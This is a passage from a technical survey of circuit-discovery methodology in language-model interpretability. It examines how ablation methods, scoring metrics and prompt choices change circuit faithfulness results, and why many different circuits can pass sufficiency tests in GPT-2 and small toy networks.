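Resample ablation can also add information. In a task about which sport an athlete plays, the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. Mean ablation of the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance among three sports. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the activations from the corrupted prompt were evidence for a wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name in an indirect-object sentence with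 a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on one scale. They study neurons whose activation differs between a true statement and a matching false one, and define the dose as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the matching statement minus the activation on the original. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1, and swapping in 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement. If the average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives 0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place.

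The experimenter therefore doesn't control the dose from zero or mean ablation, which varies from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in four language models. The effect of 68 of them changed with the dose, roughly linearly between −1 and 1. The researchers changed only one or two neurons at a time, so it is unclear how the doses would combine when someone ablates an entire complement.

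*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. But ablation can help. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) repeated its tests using zeros as the replacement values and found that a comparison set of heads, labelled "Near-zero", had the highest faithfulness of any set on several languages in one Llama model. Removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests the high scores may reflect redundancy or the removal of other heads that were interfering.

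### Components, connections and token positions

A test that keeps a whole component passes its output to every later component, while a test that keeps only selected connections passes the ablated value along all the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two on their token-copying circuits in Pythia models. The circuits were lists of connections, but the more lenient test kept every outgoing connection of any component at the start of a listed one. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The gain came from connections that weren't in the circuit, so it is not evidence for the circuit as listed. The researchers say that most circuit studies use the lenient test.

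One safeguard is to count the extra connections in the circuit's size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. A head with 200 outgoing connections therefore adds 200 to the circuit's size.

Keeping fewer connections can raise the score. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores for the indirect-object circuit when they kept only its listed connections, possibly because some of the discarded connections had made the right answer less likely.

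Other studies leave large parts of the network running. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates MLP neurons outside its circuit from layer 16 onwards, but keeps all attention heads and all earlier neurons. But it sets the zero point of its scale by ablating every head and every neuron. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0 if the parts left running can do some of the arithmetic.

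A test may also keep a head at every token position or only where the circuit lists it. A head kept at every position can pass on information from positions the explanation doesn't mention. On the docstring circuit, low scores in the position-specific test led Miller and colleagues to suspect that the circuit was doing significant work at unlisted positions. On the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, ignoring positions lowered the score.

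### The indirect-object circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by mean-ablating components at specific positions and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues found that the score moves when any of these details changes:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections, not components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use resample ablation | Lower |
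| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences for mean ablation | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The test in the first row, with specific token positions, best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Miller and colleagues think scores like these would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to choose different connections.

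Published studies average the score over prompts in different ways. Arora and colleagues divide the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, while *The Validation Gap* (2025) averages the percentages for individual prompts and looks for circuits that score between 99% and 101%. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, dividing the averages gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. The individual percentages are 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The second prompt raises this average so much only because the full model barely preferred the right answer there.

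On the indirect-object task, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores could span 50 points. A circuit with a good average score can therefore do badly on many prompts. The score on a single prompt can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may compute a very different function from the model and happen to match its output on that prompt. Adding connections can then worsen the match on that prompt while improving it over the whole task.

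Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Researchers should replace activations outside the circuit with zeros if they want the circuit to include the decision that a name comes next, or with means if they take that decision for granted and want to know how the model picks the name.

### Scores above 100% and below zero

The faithfulness score has no upper or lower limit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which seem to have one structure but turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, or with "was" if the bill is the subject of the next clause. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a circuit of 65 sparse-autoencoder features for these sentences scored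 3.48, meaning that its preference between the two continuations, measured from the fully ablated baseline, was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. A circuit of 155 features for another kind of garden-path sentence scored 0.20.

Hanna and Mueller think the first circuit probably left out many features that push the other way. As they added features, the score slowly approached 1, but this took many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand, so they don't claim to have found the full mechanism. They also averaged the ratios for individual sentences, so sentences with small denominators may have contributed to the score of 3.48.

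In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. The following examples are multiple-choice marketing questions put to a small Llama model. Performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The baseline is the full model's performance on a corrupted question.

| Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
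|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question, the full model and the baseline are only 0.12 apart, so a small overshoot more than doubles the score. On the second, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one, so a circuit that performed worse than the model did on either version scored above 1. On the third, the circuit's output favored the wrong options.

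Wu and Barez propose a bounded score as a replacement. It divides the distance between the circuit and the full model by the distance between the baseline and the full model, subtracts the result from 1, and sets negative values to 0. This score is more stable, but a 0 can mean either that the circuit overshot or that it failed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead cap the usual score at 1. The same run of the first circuit therefore gets 2.15 on the usual score, 1 with the cap and 0 on the bounded score.

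Treating 1 as the target also has a drawback. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes the version in MIB, which adds up the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, because a search that correctly finds components working against the answer will include them in its circuits and be penalized for the low scores that result.

### Prompts that the circuit was not found on

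Scores also fall when the prompts change but the ablation stays the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* includes a task in which the prompt says which object is in each box and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on new questions of that kind but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

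The researchers made 136 comparisons between variants of a task, across four tasks and three models. In 43 of them, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, after allowing for noise. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

A circuit found on addition problems in a Llama model scored −0.17 on the boxes task, so it did slightly worse than the fully ablated network. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A high score on a varied set of prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

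### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson try to make the replacement value less arbitrary. They ask how well the model could do without a component, and note that overwriting an activation can hurt performance in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect they want to measure. It can also give later components false information, which they call spoofing, by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting what the rest of the network has computed.

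Their remedy is to replace each component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of Loss(model with the component set to a, full model)

The loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the full model's. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. A random replacement's loss is the average of the losses of the constants it draws, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The proof covers zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an unrelated input. It doesn't cover activations from a matched corrupted prompt, which may carry useful information about the original.

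For the median component on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling, and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute these differences to spoofing. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation also had 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation.

Li and Janson also rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With the other kinds of ablation, automatic searches found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the manual circuit, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since Wang and colleagues had studied the model closely and had probably found the important parts.

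These results are a good reason not to treat a low score under zero ablation as proof that a circuit lacks something important. However, optimal ablation uses the constants that make the circuit perform best. In the AND network, it sets B to 1, which makes {A} sufficient, although in the intact network B is 1 only when it copies a 1 from the input. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question, because B has no information that A lacks, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know which parts produce the output. In a language model, the constants might similarly supply a general signal, such as "a name comes next", that the missing components normally compute.

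### Better scores for the same explanation

The scores can even improve without any change in the model's ordinary behaviour. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* first demonstrated this by wrapping a text classifier in the detector described earlier, which raised its ERASER scores. Given a complete text, the wrapper returns the classifier's own prediction. It assigns full confidence to the predicted class when given only the rationale, and zero confidence to that class when given the text without its rationale.

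The predictions and rationales for complete texts stay the same, but the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores both improve. On film reviews, comprehensiveness improved by an average of 0.59 and sufficiency by only 0.05, because the classifier was already about 86% confident when it saw only the rationale. On a set of yes/no questions, where there was more room to improve, sufficiency improved by 0.20. On the film reviews, randomly chosen words got a combined score of 0.77 with the wrapper, while the best real method got 0.37 without it.

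This experiment was about text, and nobody expects an ordinary network to contain such a detector. But circuit tests have the same weakness, because a network's behaviour under ablation can change while its behaviour on ordinary inputs stays the same.

### Stating the question

One reply is that different scores are not a problem if researchers use them to answer different questions. Miller and colleagues say that there is often no clearly correct method, and ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. In the network that counts "x"s, for example, the connection that carries positions belongs in the circuit if working out the positions is part of the task.

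This is a good answer for the replacement value and the choice of corrupted prompt, but not for everything. Miller and colleagues themselves say that a circuit defined by its connections should be tested on those connections, so the more lenient accuracy in the Pythia study is the accuracy of a larger circuit. The number of sentences in an average also isn't part of any question about indirect objects. And a researcher who states the question only after seeing the scores can choose the question that makes the circuit look best. That choice can matter a lot, since Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, attributes 78.8% of the variation in circuit size to the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts.

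Researchers can also check whether a result holds under several kinds of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran its main experiments with zero ablation, then repeated them with mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used four replacement rules to test its method for finding backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four, while ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

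Without these details, calling a circuit sufficient means only that it gives the right output for some set of prompts and some way of fixing the rest of the network. "{A} is sufficient" can be true of both the OR network and the AND network. The more specific claim that {A} gives the right output for both values of X when B is set to 0 is true only of the OR network, and another researcher can check it.

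## How many different circuits pass the test

Fixing the prompts and the replacement values gives "sufficient" a definite meaning, but several circuits may still qualify. Three did in the OR network, but that network has built-in redundancy, and a trained network might have only one good circuit. To investigate, researchers have tested every circuit in very small networks and searched larger networks many times.

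### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They listed every subgraph connecting the inputs to the output, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found that 85 had perfect accuracy.

They then tried to interpret each circuit by treating its neurons as logic gates. This requires choosing a cutoff between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and often more than one cutoff works. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff is 0.3 and an AND gate if it is 0.7. Méloux and colleagues accepted an interpretation only if every neuron's gate was consistent with the gates feeding it. Even so, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations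 each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could stand in for the formulas' intermediate steps under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The number of circuits that pass grows quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. The number fell as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, they could enumerate circuits only in the last few layers, where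 3,209 passed. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a sufficient circuit for the full network.

These totals overstate the number of separate routes because they include circuits that contain other passing circuits, as {A,B} contains {A}. Adding one idle connection to a passing circuit therefore increases the count. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

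### Pushing searches apart in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, because there are far too many subgraphs to test. GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 edges by Mahale's count. Chen and colleagues instead ran repeated searches and steered them toward different circuits.

They used DiscoGP, the search for sheaves that Yu and colleagues developed. It gives each edge an adjustable number l and converts it to a value σ(l) between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 when the search is inclined to keep the edge. Chen and colleagues first found one sheaf, R, and then searched again with an extra term:

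overlap penalty = (sum of σ(l) over the edges in R) / (number of edges in the network)

The penalty rises when the new search favours an edge that R already uses, and other edges don't affect it. The researchers multiplied this penalty by a weight and added it to DiscoGP's three existing ones, so the second sheaf still had to meet the original requirements.

On the indirect-object task, the penalised pair of sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. They share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them. With everything else set to zero, each sheaf gave the right name every time, and each complement was right about 46% of the time. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is only about twice that expected by chance. Without the penalty, the sheaves from two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%.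 On eight other tasks, the penalised pairs overlapped by between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every sheaf was at least 91% accurate.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 sheaves for the indirect-object task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together these used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 were in all 20 sheaves.

This is strong evidence that one search doesn't find the only sufficient circuit, but weaker evidence that the 20 sheaves work in different ways. The 11 shared edges score over 90% on the task by themselves, and Chen and colleagues cut them down to a working circuit of three edges. The average sheaf has about 928 edges, so two sheaves could share a working core of 11 edges and still overlap by less than 1%. The low percentages may mostly reflect hundreds of edges that a sheaf can include or leave out.

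Overlap also depends on what researchers count. The two sheaves that share 4.1% of their edges share 64.2% of their nodes. The higher figure doesn't show a common mechanism, because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and a set of science questions. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task.

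The definition of success also matters. Chen and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting an answer as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. When they ran EdgePruning to find circuits that only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%, compared with 34% when the circuits had to match the model's whole probability distribution. This fits the argument that fewer circuits tie when the test checks more, although the search might have missed dissimilar circuits that would also pass.

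### Why many sums nearly coincide

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why a network should have several sufficient circuits. They assume that each part of the network adds a fixed amount to the output scores on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its parts' contributions.

Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to a score. There are 20 ways to choose three of them but only ten possible totals, the whole numbers from 6 to 15, so some choices must have the same total. Others share no edges but have nearly equal totals, such as 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 and 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

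The full argument has five steps:

1. Write down what each part contributes to every score on every test prompt. If there are D scores altogether, each part has a list of D numbers, and a circuit's list is the sum of its parts' lists.
2. Round every total to the nearest multiple of a small step δ. If the circuit has s parts and none contributes more than B to any score, each total lies between −sB and sB. There are then at most (2sB/δ + 1)^D different rounded lists, with 2sB/δ rounded up.
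3. Count the circuits with s parts. If there are more circuits than rounded lists, at least two circuits must have the same rounded list, so their totals differ by at most δ on every score.
4. Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given circuit. If more circuits than that have the same rounded list, two of them must have a low overlap.
5. Suppose the network's top score always beats the runner-up by at least some margin. If neither circuit moves any score by more than half that margin, both give the same answer as the network.

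The first four steps show only that two circuits agree with each other, possibly on the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues reach the fifth step by assuming that the circuits' scores stay close to the full network's, which is most of what a sufficiency test is meant to check.

The counting argument also stops working quickly as the test gets larger. The proof treats the outputs of heads and MLP blocks as the parts. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which allows at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If each total can take 100 rounded values, the circuits outnumber the rounded lists only when D is 22 or less, enough for the scores of two names on 11 prompts. With individual edges as the parts, there are about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of 1,000 edges, and the limit rises to 968 scores, provided the edges' effects are still additive. Beyond these limits, two circuits may still give nearly the same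 scores, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The argument is therefore more useful as an explanation of why searches keep finding alternatives than as proof that GPT-2 must contain them.

### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Yavuz's experiments give some support to the idea that contributions add up. However, the subsets of neurons that passed the test were sufficient only to change an answer while the rest of the model kept running, not to produce an answer on their own.

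The main study ran the *Lion King* test described earlier, and others like it, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In 28 of 32 cases, replacing the activations of all 12 chosen neurons made the model rank the intermediate step ("Simba") above the right answer ("Scar"). Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons in the same way never did. Of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 chosen neurons, the smallest sufficient one had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each sufficient.

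Such pairs were more common when the right answer had a smaller lead. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead of less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the finding is tentative, but it is what we would expect if the neurons' effects add up, because many combinations could then overcome a small lead. In the typical case, adding the neurons' separate effects, with some scaling down, explained between 84% and 90% of the variation among subsets. The number of alternatives then depends on the size of the lead as well as on how the model works.

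An earlier study in the same paper shows how the kind of ablation can affect these counts. Yavuz gave a smaller model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Depending on the question, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets produced at least half of the group's effect. On eight of the ten questions, some of these subsets had no neurons in common.

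But when Yavuz replaced the same 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a value of 2.53. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that it was related to a particular city. A researcher would report many alternative groups of neurons behind the answer if they used only zero ablation, but would find almost no effect to explain if they used only resampling.

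### Seven analytic choices and one regulatory statement

Mahale studied how the choice among circuits could matter outside research. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". If a provider based its description of that logic on a circuit, a second analyst using the same tool ought to reach a compatible one.

Mahale repeatedly analysed the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, varying seven choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about whether the behaviour is located in early, middle or late layers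 and how many components it involves.

The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, and the statements often disagreed too:

| What Mahale held fixed | Pairs of analyses that gave different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| The evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| The number of edges, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. A regulator who received both would have good reason to doubt them. Under Mahale's most lenient standard, a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible analyses agree on it.

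The last row of the table suggests that much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, while more than a quarter had 10,000, and all of the 10,000-edge circuits led to the same statement. At a fixed size, the circuits found by search disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches did find something, then, but 27% is still a lot of disagreement about a basic fact.

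Only 877 of Mahale's 7,561 circuits met the threshold on sufficiency, which measures whether a circuit works alone. Just over half qualified on comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit. Almost every analysis that used comprehensiveness passed, while 78% of those that used sufficiency failed. The study is therefore better evidence of how much a conclusion depends on the analyst than of how many sufficient circuits GPT-2 contains.

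### Circuits that look different but transfer

The large counts would matter less if the circuits were different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this was true of the token-copying circuits they found in Pythia models. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each of five models, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts from each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

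In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%, so changing the band reduced overlap only slightly more than drawing new prompts did. In each band, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. But when tested on another sample of prompts from the same band, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate as on their own sample, depending on the model.

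They also tested the edges that seemed specific to one band. In the largest model, adding these edges to those shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others. Edges specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, edges specific to one band also helped almost as much on the other bands.

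In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges and contained most of the others. Their explanation seems plausible, and the difference mostly reversed on the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger. Still, a researcher who needed a circuit for rare words couldn't use just any of the 75.

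To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

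This is a useful check, but the two rules require different answers, so we would expect a circuit for one to fail on the other. The check doesn't show that the method can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer.

The researchers' interchange test has a similar weakness. They took the model's activations at the last position for a prompt from one band and inserted them into a run on a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. But in the largest model they did this at layer 21 of 24, by which point the activations may already contain the answer. The result shows that the answer has the same form in every band, but not that the model computed it in the same way.

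### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale presents the seven-choice study as a challenge to the idea that different circuits are samples of one mechanism. If they were, two circuits should get the same prompts right and wrong. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with unrelated errors would often agree by luck, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

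Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, chance agreement was about 59.7%, so kappa was 0.015.

This result is less damaging than it looks, because the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, and circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to agree about it. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which the circuits were right about 95% of the time, so poor accuracy can't fully explain the low agreement.

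Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured agreement on individual prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but the researchers didn't correct this for chance. Their circuits in those models had average accuracies between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they would agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore about what chance alone would produce.

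So the two studies may not disagree on this measure. In both, circuits that do the task may make largely unrelated errors. Bayat Makou and colleagues base their case on average accuracy, which transfers well between samples, but two circuits can have the same average accuracy and fail on different prompts.

Unrelated errors don't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. If two circuits share a working core but have different optional edges, those edges, and not the core, could cause the errors on the few prompts where the right answer scores only slightly higher than the wrong one. Mahale's analyses also used different kinds of ablation, which can change the output of a single circuit. It would help to know how often one circuit agrees with itself when only the ablation changes. If that kappa were also near 0, the low agreement between circuits would be weak evidence that their mechanisms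 differ.

### Many mechanisms or many samples of one

In the OR network, {A} and {B} are both right on every input. The tests in both studies would treat them as the same, because each would transfer perfectly to the other's prompts and neither would make any errors to compare. Méloux and colleagues count them as two explanations because they are in different places in the network. Researchers therefore need to decide whether they are asking where the network computes its output or what algorithm it uses.

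If researchers want to know where in the network the computation happens, they can ablate the edges that two circuits share, such as the 96 common to Chen and colleagues' two sheaves, and test what is left of each. If both remainders still produced the right name, the network would contain two separate routes. If both failed, each sheaf would depend on the shared edges, and calling them two mechanisms would be misleading. Showing that the whole sheaves overlap very little doesn't establish whether the routes are separate.

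The most useful prompts for telling algorithms apart are those on which they give different answers. A circuit for the indirect-object task might rule out the name that occurs twice, as Wang and colleagues think GPT-2 small does, or it might rule out the subject of the last clause. These methods give the same answer on ordinary sentences, but their answers should differ when an extra sentence repeats the other name too, because the first method then has two repeated names to rule out and the second is unaffected. If the 20 sheaves all failed on the same sentences of this kind, they would probably be versions of one algorithm. If some consistently failed and others didn't, the case for several algorithms would be much stronger.

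Failures to transfer are easiest to interpret when they occur in both directions, because a failure in only one direction may just mean that the larger circuit contains the smaller one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* treats failure in both directions as its strongest evidence that variants of a task can rely on different mechanisms.

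## Whether the sufficient circuit is the one the network used

Even if every sufficient circuit for a task ran the same algorithm, the network might not use that algorithm to produce its answers. Complement ablation puts a circuit in conditions that never occur in an ordinary run. A circuit that gives the right answer in those conditions may do something else, or nothing, when the rest of the network is intact.

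### Three networks with the same score

This can happen in at least three ways, and a small network can illustrate each. In all three networks, the input X is a positive number, node A copies it, and the full network outputs X. Ablating a node sets it to 0.

- **Backup:** B = X − A, and the output is A + B. As in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, B is 0 in a normal run and becomes X if A is off.
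- **Redundant:** B = X, and the output is the larger of A and B. This is the OR network with numbers in place of 0 and 1.
- **Opposed:** An extra node C copies X, B = X − 2C, and the output is 2A + B. In a normal run B is −X, so it pulls the output down. If C is off, B becomes X.

The table shows what happens when X is 3.

| Network | B in the normal run | Output of the full network | B when it runs alone | Output of {B} |
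|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Redundant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opposed | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit {B} has a perfect faithfulness score in all three networks. But in the normal run, B does nothing in the backup network, works alongside A in the redundant one, and works against A in the opposed one. Removing B from the full network distinguishes only the opposed network, where the output rises to 6. In the other two, the output stays at 3.

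### Preemption and overdetermination

The philosophical distinction between overdetermination and preemption covers two of these cases. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies it to neural networks, using a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same time and shatter it. Either rock would have been enough, so this is overdetermination, as in the redundant network. If Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, this is preemption, because Billy's rock would have shattered it if hers hadn't. Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption.

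On a simple counterfactual theory of causation, one event caused another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. By this rule, Suzy's throw isn't a cause in either story, because the bottle would have broken anyway. That seems wrong, especially in the second story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, David Lewis developed the best-known theory of this kind and revised it substantially because of doubts about how it handled preemption.

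According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), in standard usage an overdetermining cause contributes to an effect without being necessary for it. B contributes to the output in the redundant network but not in the backup network. A sufficiency test measures only what B could contribute, so B passes in both networks.

The opposed network doesn't fit either story. It is more like a case where Billy would break the bottle if he were alone, but tries to knock Suzy's rock off course when she is there.

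Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. But components whose effects add up can still each be sufficient for the answer. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, for a total of 6. Any one of them is enough to put the right name ahead, so together they overdetermine the answer, and each passes a test based on accuracy. They don't overdetermine the logit difference, because removing any one lowers it from 6 to 4, so none is redundant in explaining it.

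Chen and colleagues say that their low-overlap sheaves, unlike backups, are already active when the model runs normally. If so, that rules out the backup case but not the opposed case, in which B is active but works against the output it produces alone.

### A sheaf with three edges

The three-edge circuit that Chen and colleagues found among the edges shared by their 20 indirect-object sheaves may be an example of the opposed case. It is a chain:

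1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the values of head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output.

With every other connection set to zero, this chain ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

Wang and colleagues also describe a head 10.7. It is one of their two negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. The two papers probably refer to the same head. Both count layers from zero, and Wang and colleagues also count heads from zero, since one of their heads is 10.0. The labels match if Chen and colleagues number heads the same way, as is usual for this model.

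Oddly, a head that normally works against the right answer produces it on its own. The explanation below is an inference from the two papers, not a finding of either.

An attention head uses queries and keys to determine which tokens it attends to, and values to determine what it copies from them. The sheaf keeps only the connection to the head's values. With no input to its queries and keys, the head can't distinguish one token from another, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "John" gets 2/14 of the attention and "Mary" gets 1/14. Suppose full attention to a name would lower its logit by 14. The head then lowers the logit for "John" by 2 and the logit for "Mary" by 1, which leaves "Mary" ahead.

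In the full network, the head's queries and keys work normally, and it attends mainly to "Mary", as the name movers do. If it gave half its attention to "Mary" and a tenth to "John", it would lower "Mary" by 7 and "John" by 1.4, which favours "John", the wrong name. On this reading, the isolated head finds the answer by suppressing whichever name occurs more often, while in the full network it mostly suppresses the answer.

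Wang and colleagues simulated heads attending perfectly to a name, and their results give this some support. The simulation follows nearly the same path as the sheaf, from the first MLP block through the head's value and output weights to the logits. For the negative name movers, the name was among the five tokens whose logits fell most 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

The reading is also easy to test by adding a sentence that mentions Mary again. Both names then occur twice, so the isolated head should do little better than chance. The full network still got most of these sentences right in the earlier experiment with "Mary had a good day".

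Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact network:

| Edges removed | Accuracy of the full network |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

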